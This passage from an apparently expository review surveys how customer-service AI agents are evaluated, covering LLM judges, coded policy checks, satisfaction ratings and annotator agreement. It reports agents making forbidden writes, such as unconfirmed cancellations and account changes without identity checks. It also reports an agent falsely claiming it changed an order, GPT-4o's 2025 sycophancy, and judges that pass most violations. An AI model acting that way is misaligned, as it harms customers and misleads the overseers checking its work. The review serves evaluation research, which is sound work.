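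Im sampled the 120 conversations unevenly to include enough disagreements between evaluators, then weighted the results to represent all 2,160. The table shows the weighted agreement with the final human labels.

| Evaluator | Task | Policy | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-state scoring | 81.8% | 65.3% | 75.8% |
| LLM judge | 58.4% | 67.2% | 57.5% |
| LLM judge with the policy | 62.2% | 67.1% | 60.0% |
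| Boundary evaluator | 76.6% | 59.5% | 70.8% |
| Answering "yes" every time | 56.8% | 68.8% | 55.6% |

On the task question, the judge barely improves on a rule that passes every conversation. Im reports that the judge had a false-pass rate of 39.9% and a false-fail rate of 1.8%, both as shares of all conversations. The humans passed 56.8% of conversations and failed the other 43.2%, so the judge passed 39.9 / 43.2, or about 92%, of the conversations that the humans failed. For end-state scoring, the same calculation gives 7.0 / 43.2, or about 16%.

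The sample included 11 forbidden writes, and the judge passed all of them, with or without the policy. The original prompts had truncated long tool results and conversations, so Im reran the judge with the full text. The judge then passed 10 of the 11 without the policy and all 11 with it.

End-state scoring and the boundary evaluator both marked all 11 conversations as failures. The boundary evaluator's result follows from how Im defined the 11. A conversation counted only if the annotators had answered "no" on commitment and the agent had made a write in a task that called for none, and the boundary evaluator fails every such conversation. These conversations are also easy for end-state scoring to catch, since an unwanted write normally leaves the database in the wrong state.

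A broader test uses the 53 conversations in which the annotators judged the write decision wrong for any reason. End-state scoring marked 40 of them as failures, the boundary evaluator 24, and the GPT-4.1-mini judges between 6 and 9. In 25 of the 29 that the boundary evaluator missed, the task called for a write and the agent made one, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time.

The boundary evaluator beats the GPT-4.1-mini judges on task and commitment without using a language model, but it is given part of the answer. In the cancellation example, most of the policy judgement is deciding that no write should happen, and the evaluator reads this from the benchmark. Im suggests that a company could specify in advance which types of request call for a write. This would work for requests that the policy always allows or always forbids, but not for cancellations, which the airline allows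 for some bookings and not for others.

With the benchmark's ordinary agent software, the boundary evaluator found forbidden writes in 58 of 300 airline conversations (19.3%) but only 2 of 240 shop conversations (0.8%). Im suggests this is because few of the shop tasks require a refusal. Shop tools that reject forbidden changes could also explain part of the difference, since Im did not count failed attempts as writes.

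### Stronger judges

Im also had two stronger models judge the 120 labelled conversations, again with the full text. The last column covers the 55 conversations that the annotators considered correct on all three questions.

| Evaluator | Agreement on task | Agreement on commitment | Forbidden writes passed (of 11) | Fully correct conversations failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 60.4% | 58.1% | 10 | 1 |
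| GPT-4.1-mini with the policy | 61.5% | 59.8% | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.7% | 60.3% | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with the policy | 61.5% | 59.3% | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.7% | 67.3% | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 58.0% | 55.7% | 0 | 40 |
| Boundary evaluator | 76.6% | 70.8% | 0 | 2 |
| End-state scoring | 81.8% | 75.8% | 0 | 9 |

GPT-4.1 did about as well as its smaller version. GPT-5.6 Sol, a reasoning model, was clearly better on the task question when it did not have the policy. It passed about 30% of the conversations that the humans failed on that question and failed about 23% of those the humans passed. It still passed 6 of the 11 forbidden writes.

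With the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol passed none of the 11 and failed 51 of the 53 conversations with a wrong write decision. But it also failed 40 of the 55 fully correct conversations, so a company relying on it would have to review many good conversations to find the bad ones. The policy made the strongest judge much stricter but barely changed the weaker ones. These results come from one prompt, and a prompt that explained which breaches matter might have produced a different balance between catching bad conversations and failing good ones.

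Eleven cases is also a very small sample. If GPT-5.6 Sol passes 6 of 11 forbidden writes, its true pass rate could be anywhere from about 23% to 83%, and the range is wider if several of the 11 come from the same task.

The study has other limits. Im was one of the two annotators, and the other was a product manager at the same company who had no part in designing the study. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini date from April 2025, and newer agents may make fewer forbidden writes, or different ones. All the judges came from OpenAI. These limits least affect the finding that GPT-4.1-mini passed nearly everything, because the comparison with end-state scoring on all 2,160 conversations also shows it.

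### Why the policy question is hard for people

The two annotators agreed least on the policy question. In the first round, they gave the same answer for 65.0% of conversations, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.317. Their kappa was 0.686 on the task question and 0.477 on the commitment question.

They then met once and agreed to judge the state at the end of the conversation, so an agent that made a mistake and corrected it would count as compliant. They relabelled all 120 conversations on policy, again working separately. Raw agreement rose to 74.2%, but kappa fell to 0.306.

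This happened because both annotators now answered "compliant" more often. Solving the kappa formula for chance agreement gives about 49% in the first round and 63% in the second, a larger rise than in raw agreement. Gwet's AC1, a statistic that is less sensitive to lopsided answers, rose from 0.315 to 0.595. Whether the meeting helped therefore depends on which statistic is used.

The meeting also changed the question. Under the new criterion, an agent that quotes the wrong fee and corrects it before charging the customer has followed the policy, which seems sensible. But under a literal reading, an agent may also pass if it changes a booking without asking for the customer's "yes", as long as the policy allows the change itself. A company that wants to know whether its agents ask for confirmation would need the stricter version.

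None of the four main evaluators agreed with the final policy labels as often as a rule that calls every conversation compliant. That rule would be right 68.8% of the time but would never find a violation. The GPT-4.1-mini judges behave much like it because they pass almost every conversation. End-state scoring and the boundary evaluator also fail agents for doing too little. An agent that looks for a booking, can't find it and gives up has not helped the customer, but it may not have broken any rule.

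Two annotators with the same policy and criterion agreed on about 74% of conversations before discussion, so an evaluator scored against their labels can hardly be expected to do much better than 68.8%. The differences among the four evaluators could be due to chance, and their order changed when Im kept only the 89 conversations on which the annotators had agreed independently. Im therefore does not rank them on policy.

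### Violations behind a correct end state

Judging an agent only by the final state of the database can miss a broken rule when the result happens to be correct. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz et al., 2026) gives the example of a customer who wants to cancel a booking and says they made it that morning. The policy allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking, and the agent cancels without looking up the date. If the customer told the truth, the database ends up correct and the agent gets full marks.

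In another example, a clinic charges "Gold" members less. When a patient asked for an appointment and mentioned being a Gold member, almost every agent tested applied the discount without checking, which does harm only if the patient is lying.

To find such cases, Rabinovich and colleagues used ToolGuard, a system in which a language model turns a written policy into code that checks each write. The code for a cancellation, for example, looks up the booking and compares its date with the current time. They replayed this code for every write in a finished conversation, and whenever it needed a piece of information, they searched the earlier tool results for it. If the agent had never obtained that information from a tool but the conversation still ended in the correct state, they counted a near-miss.

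They ran six models on the 50 airline tasks from the audited version of τ²-bench, four times each. Near-misses occurred in 8% to 17% of the conversations in which the agent made or attempted a change. Im mistakenly cites this range as a share of calls. The rate among successful conversations is higher, because the total includes conversations that ended in the wrong state and so could not count as near-misses. Agents most often failed to check that a new flight was available before moving a customer onto it.

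The accuracy of this method depends heavily on the code that searches the log. One of the researchers labelled about 400 conversations by hand and found near-misses in 7% of them. Search code from Claude Sonnet 4 matched these labels perfectly. Code from GPT-5.1-Codex also found every near-miss, but only 35% to 41% of the cases it flagged were real. Rabinovich and colleagues chose the Claude code because it did best on these labels, so the perfect match probably overstates its accuracy a little.

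*PolicyGuide* (2026) counts calls, but only in conversations that ended correctly. An ordinary agent had skipped at least one required look-up before 25.4% of its successful changes in the airline tasks and 47.6% in the shop tasks. These rates are not directly comparable with those in *Near-Miss* because the agents and the checking code differ, but they suggest that agents often get the right result without checking that they are allowed to act.

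A correct end state can also hide violations other than missing look-ups. *LeanGuard* (2026) describes a system that checks an agent's calls against formal rules and stops those that break them. On τ²-bench, the system stopped 572 calls for lack of authorisation, more than for any other reason. Of these, 338 would have made a change that the customer had not confirmed.

Other breaches are trivial. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) used a language model to extract rules from the agent's instructions and judge τ²-bench conversations against them. The judge found at least one breach in 48 (83%) of the 58 conversations in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned a full reward. In one of them, the agent correctly cancelled two duplicate bookings but lost points for telling the customer that the new itinerary "makes more sense", which the judge classed as a subjective comment.

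Claude 3.5 Sonnet's most common breach was sending the customer a message and calling a tool at the same time, which the airline policy forbids. This accounted for 449 of the 723 breaches that Sharma and colleagues counted for this agent. Few customers or companies would care about it, but the same checks also found seven cases in which o4-mini changed an account without verifying who the customer was. A count of conversations with "at least one violation" gives both kinds of breach equal weight.

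These results suggest another explanation for the 40 fully correct conversations that GPT-5.6 Sol marked as failures in Im's study. With the policy in its prompt, the judge may have enforced procedural rules that the annotators had agreed to overlook. If so, some of the 40 do contain violations on a strict reading of the policy, and the judge and the annotators were applying different standards. Im released the judges' outputs, so anyone could check this by reading the 40 conversations.

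Sharma and colleagues also found that scores for following the rules only weakly predicted whether the agent reached the correct end state. The area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen failed conversation scores worse than a randomly chosen successful one, was 0.68. Guessing would give 0.5. The link was weak because many agents broke a rule and still reached the correct end state, while others followed every rule and didn't reach it.

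### Finding the broken rule in a dialogue

A more exact test of a judge is to plant violations in a conversation and check whether the judge finds them. *CompliBench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) generated 318 customer-service dialogues for airlines, healthcare and insurance. The researchers started with real companies' guidelines and replaced some rules with incompatible versions. A language model playing the agent followed the altered guidelines, while the judge received the originals. The researchers therefore knew which turns broke which rule without needing people to label them.

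For every turn, the judge had to name the rule that applied and say whether the agent had broken it. The dialogues averaged 16.6 turns and 3.7 violations. Yang and colleagues deliberately made the task hard by keeping an altered rule only if another LLM judge had missed the violation it caused.

| Judge | Violating turns flagged | Conversations with every turn right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51–57% | 11–18% |
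| GPT-5 | 78–84% | 28–47% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91–95% | 49–57% |

The ranges cover the three industries. Low figures in the last column are compatible with high accuracy on individual turns. A judge that was right about 95% of turns, with errors spread at random, would get every turn right in only about 43% of conversations of this length. For a company that wants to find violations, the middle column and the judge's false-alarm rate matter more.

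Yang and colleagues read the errors GPT-5 made as a judge and found that most began when it chose the wrong rule. It did this in 180 of the 256 violations it missed. The agent's behaviour resembled another stage of the procedure, so GPT-5 compared it with the rule for that stage and found nothing wrong. Choosing the wrong rule was also the most common error on compliant turns (119 of 208), but there it counted as an error even if the verdict was correct. In one insurance call, GPT-5 correctly judged a polite goodbye compliant but applied the rule for transferring callers instead of the rule for ending calls.

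In some of the remaining errors, GPT-5 marked compliant turns as violations because it invented requirements, such as exact wording where the guideline allowed a paraphrase. In others, it marked violations as compliant because the agent had done something close to what the guideline required. In several airline dialogues, for example, the agent continued the conversation when it should have transferred the customer to a person, and GPT-5 missed the violation.

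Yang and colleagues trained a small model, based on Qwen3-8B, to check whether agents followed the rules. It did better than GPT-5 at finding violations and at getting whole conversations right. Although they trained it only on airline dialogues, it also did well on healthcare and insurance. But all the test dialogues came from the same generator as the training data, so the results don't show how well it would do on real calls.

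GPT-4o flagged more than half of the violating turns, but GPT-4.1 in Im's study passed 9 or 10 of the 11 forbidden writes. One possible reason is that Yang and colleagues made the judge name a rule for every turn instead of giving one verdict on the whole conversation. Another is that the violations in their study are visible in the agent's words, whereas to recognise a forbidden cancellation, a judge has to find the booking date, ticket class and insurance in the tool results and compare them with the policy.

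### Checking one rule at a time

Im proposes breaking down the policy question in a similar way. Each clause would become a separate check on events in the log, and people would mark the clauses that are open to interpretation. Several groups have built versions of this and measured how well they work.

The strictest way to check adherence is to turn the rules into ordinary code. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, did this for a scheme in which an agent's provider automatically pays the user if the agent breaks a promise. They tested their code on 327 airline and shop conversations from 𝜏³-Bench, with two fairly small models as agents. They used the majority verdict of three language models as reference labels, and this verdict matched human labels in 27 of 30 conversations. By these labels, 274 of the 327 conversations contained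 a violation.

With the benchmark's ordinary logs, the code detected a violation in only 49 of the 274 conversations (18%). Many of the rules depend on the customer's consent, which the logs contain only as free text, and code can't reliably determine whether a reply like "sure, but what about the other bag?" counts as consent. Hua and colleagues then added a tool that let the agent ask for permission and record the answer as structured data, which raised the number to 164 (60%). With each setup, the code raised only one false alarm in the 53 conversations without a violation.

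A coded check can therefore be trusted when it reports a violation, but a result of no violations is weak evidence that the agent kept to the rules. Some rules can't be coded at all because they require judgement, such as whether a message was appropriate. But code can also apply a rule too literally when the rule has exceptions. In a test with office tasks, one rule required the agent to read a document before sharing it, and the code flagged agents that hadn't done so even when the user had explicitly asked them to share it.

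*Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026) keeps the language model but splits its work into smaller steps. A "writer" model reads the conversation and produces a ledger, a factual account of every action with its amounts, targets and results. The writer isn't given any policy, so it can't slant the account towards a verdict. A "reader" model then checks the ledger against one rule at a time, without access to the original conversation. If the company adds a rule later, it can reuse the same ledgers.

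They compared this with having the same 12-billion-parameter model reread the full record for each rule, using eight sets of rules across three benchmarks. The ledger gave a significantly higher AUC on four sets, with no significant difference on the other four. The largest gain, 0.151, was on τ-bench rules written in plain language without tool names. Checking seven rules against a τ-bench conversation with the ledger took less than half as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as rereading the conversation for each rule, including the tokens used to write the ledger.

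Most of these rules are much simpler than an airline's. A typical one forbids the agent to cancel a reservation under any conditions. Nagarajan and colleagues chose rules whose correct verdict a script could compute from the tool results, so the results are little evidence about clauses that need interpretation. On the simpler τ-bench rules, a list of tool calls extracted by a rule-based program did better than the ledger. But half of that comparison is unfair to the ledger, because the writer's input text left out the tool calls of one of the two agents.

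The ledgers were particularly weak on rules about what a message said and on facts buried in long tool outputs. When a rule required counting orders or adding up amounts, they also did worse than a larger model that reread the conversation.

Any method that checks one action at a time can miss violations of rules about totals. If an agent may refund up to $100 per customer and gives one customer three refunds of $40, each refund passes the check, but the $120 total breaks the rule. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes this and other ways a process can break a policy even though every step passes its own check. *LatentRiskBench* (2026) has pairs of records that end in the same action, which is allowed in one and forbidden in the other because of earlier events. A checker that looks only at the last action would give both the same verdict. Code can keep a running total, but only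 if the person who wrote the check knew to include one.

Code can check three of the four conditions in the airline's cancellation policy, because the database holds the booking time, the ticket class and whether the airline cancelled the flight. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) likewise found that coded airline rules help when the stored data are enough to decide the matter. The fourth condition is travel insurance that covers the customer's reason for cancelling. Code can confirm that the insurance exists, but a person or a language model has to read what the customer wrote and decide whether the reason is covered.

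## Satisfaction: was the user content, and did the agent do well?

A customer may be happy with an agent that failed at the task, or annoyed with one that did what they asked and followed every rule but took twenty messages. So companies that check task success and rule-following usually also want to know how the conversation felt to the customer.

Researchers use the word "satisfaction" for at least four different measurements. The most direct is the user's own rating after the conversation. In the second, a third party reads the conversation and guesses how the user felt, and in the third, a language model does this. For the fourth, a company tracks what users do, such as whether they come back or ask for a human.

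It is often unclear which of these a published result measures. For *A benchmark for joint dialogue satisfaction, emotion recognition, and emotion state transition* (2026), labellers tagged the sentiment in each dialogue, and a script converted the tags into satisfaction labels. In *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025), a DeepSeek model scored users' satisfaction with programming help from 1 to 5. Reviewers who looked for thanks and complaints in the users' next messages agreed with the model in over 87% of cases. Both the model and the reviewers were guessing, since nobody asked the users.

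A prompt can also replace user satisfaction with answer quality without anyone noticing. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) includes a baseline judge, a language model prompted to predict the user's satisfaction from 1 to 5. But the prompt's scoring guide reserves a 5 for answers that are specific, complete and ready to use, and a 1 for answers that are irrelevant or misleading. A model that follows this guide is grading the answer, even though a user in a hurry might well give a complete answer a 2.

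Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, distinguish first-person evaluation, by the people a system is meant to serve, from third-person evaluation, by outsiders who have only a description of those people. To test how well outsiders do, they gave crowd workers profiles of real survey respondents and asked which of two answers each respondent had given, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The majority vote of three workers was right in 190 of 300 cases (63.3%), and GPT-4 was right in 187 (62.3%).

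GPT-4 therefore matched people at this task, but both did poorly. A profile is a poor guide to someone's opinions, whereas a transcript holds more clues to a customer's mood. GPT-4 did better, at 72.8%, when predicting which of two chatbot responses a person had preferred. It was right in 108 of the 120 cases where it declared high certainty, but these were only about an eighth of the total.

### PARADISE: predicting the user's rating

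The idea of replacing users' ratings with a prediction is older than language models. Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997), in *PARADISE*, proposed it for telephone systems that gave out information such as train times. They treated the user's satisfaction as the thing to maximise and assumed that it depends on whether the task succeeded and on what the dialogue cost the user in time and trouble:

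Performance = α × N(κ) − Σ wᵢ × N(cᵢ)

Here κ measures task success. It applies the kappa formula to the agreement between the details that the user and agent ended up with, such as the departure city, and the correct ones. Each cᵢ is a cost, such as the number of utterances or the number spent repairing misunderstandings. N converts each quantity to a z-score, (x − mean) / standard deviation, so that utterances and kappas are on the same scale. The weights α and wᵢ come from a linear regression fitted to users' survey ratings.

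Walker and colleagues illustrate the method with invented data for 16 users and two train-timetable agents. Agent A confirms every detail with a separate question. Agent B slips the confirmation into its next question, which makes for much shorter calls. The regression drops the number of utterances, which nearly duplicates the number of repairs, and leaves

Performance = 0.40 × N(κ) − 0.78 × N(repairs)

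Agent A's average κ is 0.24 standard deviations above the overall mean, but its number of repairs is 0.69 above, so it scores 0.40 × 0.24 − 0.78 × 0.69 ≈ −0.44. Agent B scores +0.44.

Agent A got every detail right for six of its eight users, and agent B for four of eight. The formula still ranks B higher because the users preferred it. The numbers are invented and the difference is not statistically significant, but the example shows that "performance" under this method means whatever pleases users, and that accuracy counts only as far as they notice and care about it.

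Walker and colleagues see it as an advantage that once researchers have the weights, they no longer need to collect ratings, but they warn against using the same weights for other agents or tasks. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) describes tests on three real systems, for email, voice dialling and train times. The formula could predict ratings, but its accuracy on new systems varied widely from one to another, and it could not distinguish between groups of users. According to *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), researchers now use PARADISE mostly as a baseline for newer methods.

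Language model training still uses this basic idea. *Neural Models and Language Model Prompting for the Multidimensional Evaluation* (Elizabeth, Kasicka and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers fit reward models to human judgements by regression and then use the models' predictions to train chatbots.

In *Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment* (Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), programmers used an AI assistant to check whether a hospital-records program met requirements drawn from US privacy law. Two experts had worked out the right answers beforehand. The programmers agreed with the assistant's answers 91% to 94% of the time, with average ratings of about 3.3 out of 4. But the assistant did poorly when measured against the experts' answers. Its F1 score, which combines missed and wrong answers and is 1 at best, was 0.38 for whether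 the program met the requirement and 0.20 for where in the code to look. One participant strongly agreed with the assistant when it pointed to the code for resetting passwords, although the requirement was about creating them.

In their regression on 32 of these dialogues, long responses and many turns supplying data lowered satisfaction, while initiative by the assistant raised it. Task success dropped out of the model, but with so few dialogues and 21 candidate predictors, the regression could have missed a real effect. The gap between the users' own ratings and accuracy is firmer evidence. Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues warn developers not to optimise an assistant against the fitted formula, since this could make its wrong answers more convincing.

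### GAUGE: satisfied customers and failed tasks

*GAUGE*, a 2026 study from Amazon, examines a common way of choosing between versions of a customer-service agent. Simulated customers talk with each version, an LLM judge (which the study calls the gate) scores the transcripts, and the team releases the version with the higher score. The study tests whether high scores from LLM judges or people mean that the agent completed the task according to τ²-bench.

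The customers in the study were simulated, so three third-party readers rated satisfaction for 150 conversations on a scale from 1 to 7. Their average rating was 5 or more for 40 conversations, and the agent had failed the task in 23 of those 40 (57.5%).

The 57.5% failure rate among conversations that satisfied the panel is almost the same as the rate among all conversations, which was 57.3% (86 of 150). By subtraction, 63 of the 110 conversations that did not satisfy the panel failed, which is also 57.3%. Knowing that the panel liked a conversation therefore barely changes the odds that the agent succeeded. If 90% of all conversations had failed, the same 57.5% would have made satisfaction a useful sign of success.

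With only forty conversations, the true failure rate among satisfying ones could be anywhere from about 42% to 72%. The correlation between satisfaction and success over all 150 conversations is better evidence. It was −0.147, close to zero and, if anything, in the wrong direction. The panel also rated respect, clarity, helpfulness and willingness to return, and none of these had a correlation with success stronger than 0.17 in either direction. The five ratings mostly rose and fell together, so they are closer to one general impression than to five separate tests.

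In one shop conversation, for example, a customer wanted all pending T-shirt orders changed to purple. The agent said it had made both changes, but one order was unchanged. The panel saw only the messages, as a customer would, and gave the conversation 5.5.

The researchers also told the panel to rate "the feeling of being served, not the mechanics", and said that an agent can feel great without solving the problem. People who follow these instructions will set the outcome aside even where they can see it. The result is therefore strong evidence about satisfaction in this narrow sense, but weaker evidence about how customers would feel, since that may well depend on whether they got their T-shirts.

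One of the agents that the researchers deliberately damaged could take only six steps, so it stopped mid-task and never completed one. The panel still gave it an average rating of 4.64, compared with 4.15 for the standard version. Each average comes from roughly a dozen conversations, and one fully functional version got only 3.24, so the order of individual versions is mostly noise. But the panel clearly did not mark the six-step agent down for never finishing a task.

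#### The gate and the proxy

The researchers gave LLM judges two roles. The gate judge plays an operations supervisor who reads the whole transcript, including the tool calls and the customer's goal, and puts policy and task resolution ahead of manners. The proxy judge plays an ordinary shopper who sees only the visible messages and rates how the conversation felt. Its ratings stand in for the human ratings that developers often use to check a gate.

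The researchers ran both on about 3,700 conversations by undamaged agents. In the table, an AUC of 0.5 is again no better than guessing.

| Who rated | Failed, of all conversations | Failed, of those rated highly | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human panel (150 conversations) | 57.3% | 57.5% | 0.44 |
| Proxy | 40.2% | 32.7% | 0.49 |
| Gate | 40.2% | 20.0% | 0.73 |

A conversation that the gate approves is half as likely to have failed as the average conversation. The gate was less useful on the panel's 150 conversations, where 30 of the 63 it approved had failed (47.6%, compared with 57.3% of all 150).

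*GAUGE* goes a little too far in treating the proxy as just as uninformative as the panel. In a further test, the researchers replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5.4 as the simulated customer. Of the conversations the proxy approved, 69.8% had failed with GPT-5.4, compared with 52.9% with Sonnet. The researchers take both rates as evidence against satisfaction because they exceed 20%, the most they would accept from a good gate. But the average rewards in this test imply that 79% of all conversations failed with GPT-5.4 and 68% with Sonnet. The failure rate among approved conversations was therefore 9 points lower than the overall rate with GPT-5.4 and 15 points lower with Sonnet.

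Averaging over an agent's conversations also helps. The researchers compared 25 agents, made from 13 models. Among pairs of agents whose success rates differed by at least 10 points, the worse agent got the higher average score in only 10.4% of pairs with the proxy and 0.9% with the gate. So satisfaction usually distinguishes a good agent from a bad one, but there are exceptions. One version of Qwen3-32B completed 37% of its tasks and GPT-5.4 completed 77%, yet their average proxy scores were 5.60 and 5.56.

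Most release decisions are between versions much closer than this. For pairs less than 10 points apart, the gate favoured the worse agent 31% of the time. Averaging four judges did not change this error rate. Declining to rank pairs whose scores were too close to call cut it to 14.8%, but left more than half of the pairs in this range unranked. The main judge, Claude Opus 4.8, also gave Claude agents higher scores than GPT-5.5 did, by a margin 0.75 points larger than for other companies' agents.

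Recording whether each conversation ended normally is free, and it was enough to identify the agents that the researchers had crippled. Among the undamaged agents, however, 96.5% of failed conversations ended normally, so this check catches agents that break down but misses those that do the wrong thing and still end the conversation normally. The researchers recommend periodically testing the gate against a benchmark with known outcomes, especially when the judge or the range of agents changes. Between tests, they recommend trusting it only for differences it has been shown to detect.

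In *GAUGE*, the LLM judges' scores correlated with the human panel's at 0.846 and 0.827, about as high as the 0.85 correlation between the human raters. This is a problem for anyone hoping to replace human raters, because a company that checked its judge against this panel would see excellent agreement but still not know whether its agents complete their tasks.

### What readers reward

Readers with different instructions do respond to the outcome. Kim, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *PIPA*, which they later retitled *AURA*, argue that satisfaction depends on what the agent does along the way as well as on the result. They score an agent from 0 to 1 on five things:

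- State consistency: whether its internal steps match what the user asked for.
- Tool efficiency: (calls − failed calls) / (calls + failed calls).
- Observation alignment: whether the information it presents fits the request.
- Policy alignment: the share of rules it follows.
- Task completion: the benchmark's own score.

An LLM judge, Llama 3.3 70B, marks the parts that need reading. Kim and colleagues then had 16 participants compare pairs of τ-bench conversations, each with a simulated customer, and choose the more satisfying one. Each participant saw three airline pairs and three retail pairs.

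The airline pairs came from GPT-4o mini and Mistral Large, which both completed 26% of their tasks but averaged 0.64 and 0.56 over the five measures. Participants preferred the agent with the higher average. The shop pairs came from Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, which both averaged 0.64 but completed 15% and 36% of their tasks. For these pairs, participants preferred the agent that completed more tasks.

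Kim and colleagues conclude that both the process and the outcome matter. The shop result is hard to interpret because the average includes task completion. Gemini failed more tasks but matched Llama's average, almost entirely because it scored higher on state consistency (0.60 against 0.32). Customers never see the internal steps that this score measures, so it is not surprising that Gemini's advantage there won it few votes. The airline result rests on a single pair of models, which could differ in ways that none of the five scores capture. When participants explained their choices, they most often mentioned conciseness and task completion.

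These participants apparently cared about success, while the *GAUGE* panel's ratings were unrelated to it. This is probably because Kim and colleagues showed participants the user's goal and mentioned task completion in the guidelines as something to consider, whereas *GAUGE* told its panel to rate the feeling. The agents and the rating method also differed, so the comparison is loose. But it suggests that a "satisfaction" score depends a good deal on whether raters know what the customer wanted and are told to consider whether the customer got it.

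### Guessing on behalf of a simulated customer

In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique (2026) asked whether an agent should adapt to its customer's personality. They generated 9,000 hotel and restaurant conversations in which a language model played a customer with one strong trait, such as anxiety or hostility. They gave the agent either no information about the trait, an instruction to adapt to whatever it noticed, or the name of the trait.

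Two LLM judges, Gemma 4 and GPT-5-mini, compared matched conversations and chose the agent that the user would find more satisfying, leaving task success aside. They preferred the agent that adapted to what it noticed over the neutral one by 60% to 35%. The judges also rated the adaptive agents slightly lower for truthfulness, a difference that a company looking only at satisfaction scores would have missed.

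To check the judges, Shoaeinaeini and colleagues recruited people through the website Prolific to compare 175 of the pairs. Two people compared each pair, and each could choose either conversation or "About the same".

| Agreement | All ratings | Without ties |
|---|---|---|
| Between a judge and a person | 59.0% (kappa 0.337) | 76.3% (kappa 0.525) |
| Between two people | 47.4% (kappa 0.189) | 65.1% (kappa 0.304) |

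Ties account for much of the disagreement. People called a tie in 22% of their ratings, GPT-5-mini in 7.4% of pairs and Gemma 4 in 0.6%, so almost every time a person saw no difference, the judge counted as disagreeing. Leaving ties out raises agreement by about 17 points, both between people and judges and among people. The gap between the two rates barely changes, so the judges' low tie rates don't explain why people agreed more with the judges than with one another. Exceeding the agreement among people is also a low standard, because two people agree on fewer than half the pairs.

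The judges' reluctance to call ties affects the main results. In the 60%-to-35% comparison, they called a tie in only about 5% of cases. A person would probably have seen no difference in many more, so the judges make the preference look stronger than people would find it.

Shoaeinaeini and colleagues call this "an observer judgment of presumed satisfaction". The customers were language models, so there were no first-person ratings to match. The study shows that LLM judges guess satisfaction much as human observers do, but not whether either guess matches the feelings of a real anxious or hostile customer. The one direct comparison, from τ-bench, is not encouraging, since GPT-5.1 rated the experience more favourably than the participants did.

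### Who answers, and what users do instead

Ratings from real users avoid the guessing, but the users who give them may not be typical. Agnost AI, a software vendor, argues that most users never rate a conversation and that those who do are mainly delighted or furious. This is a sales argument rather than a measurement, but such a pattern could badly skew the ratings.

Suppose an agent leaves 800 of 1,000 customers content and 200 annoyed. If 5% of the content customers answer the survey and 20% of the annoyed ones do, the company receives 40 good ratings and 40 bad ones. It will report 50% satisfaction when the true figure is 80%. Collecting more responses at the same rates will not help, because annoyed customers will still be overrepresented.

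This is less of a problem for comparisons between agents, as long as the response rates stay the same. If a new version leaves 850 customers content, the survey gives about 59%, which exaggerates the improvement but still shows that there was one. The survey could show a change in the wrong direction if the new version also changed who answers, for instance by ending conversations so abruptly that annoyed customers leave before the survey appears.

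Average satisfaction also depends on the mix of customers. In *GAUGE*, agents had the same success rate with anxious customers as with sceptical ones, but the proxy's satisfaction scores for the two groups differed by 1.2 points out of 7. If more anxious people contact a company in December, its average satisfaction can change without any change in the agent.

Behaviour can be observed for every user, including those who ignore surveys. Agnost AI recommends watching for customers who ask for a human or open a support ticket after a conversation the agent had marked as resolved. *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models* describes a method for finding signs of satisfaction in what users type. But behaviour needs interpreting too. A customer who returns the next day may like the service or may still be waiting for a refund, and one who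 asks for a human may want someone to overrule a correct refusal.

### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update within days because the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company's tests had not prevented the release.

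Before a launch, OpenAI ran automatic tests, had experienced staff talk with the model, and gave it to a small number of users while others kept the old version. It tracked these users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The automatic tests generally looked good and the users seemed to like the model, but some of the experienced staff felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and launched the model.

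The update had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. If so, the ratings shaped the model's behaviour and then helped to approve it, even though a test based on users' approval is a poor safeguard against a model that has learned to win it.

In this case the ratings came from real users, not from third parties guessing how users felt, and people did like the model in the short term. But its behaviour went against OpenAI's written principles, which discourage flattery, and none of the tests required for release measured that. Similarly, the customer in the airline example was content, but the cancellation broke a rule.

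OpenAI now says it will block a launch over concerns about behaviour even when user tests look good. The case supports listening to expert testers, but it does not show how much weight to give their doubts. Several of them worried about the model's tone and style, but they were not explicitly testing for flattery. OpenAI also does not report how often testers had similar misgivings about updates that turned out to be fine.

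## How far human raters agree with one another

The two annotators in Im's study worked from the same policy and criterion, yet their kappa on whether the agent had followed the policy was only 0.306. Such disagreement also affects any check of an LLM judge against human labels. Better-run rating studies would reduce this disagreement but not eliminate it.

### From recruiting raters to a final label

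Suppose an airline wants reference labels for 200 conversations, and the question is whether the agent kept to the cancellation policy.

The airline first chooses its raters. Staff who apply the policy every day will probably agree with one another more than crowd workers will, but partly because they share habits, including bad ones. The choice of raters can also affect the result. Finch, Finch and Choi (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation*, had four groups of people evaluate the same four chatbots. Scores on a rating scale differed little between groups, but choices between two chatbots varied more.

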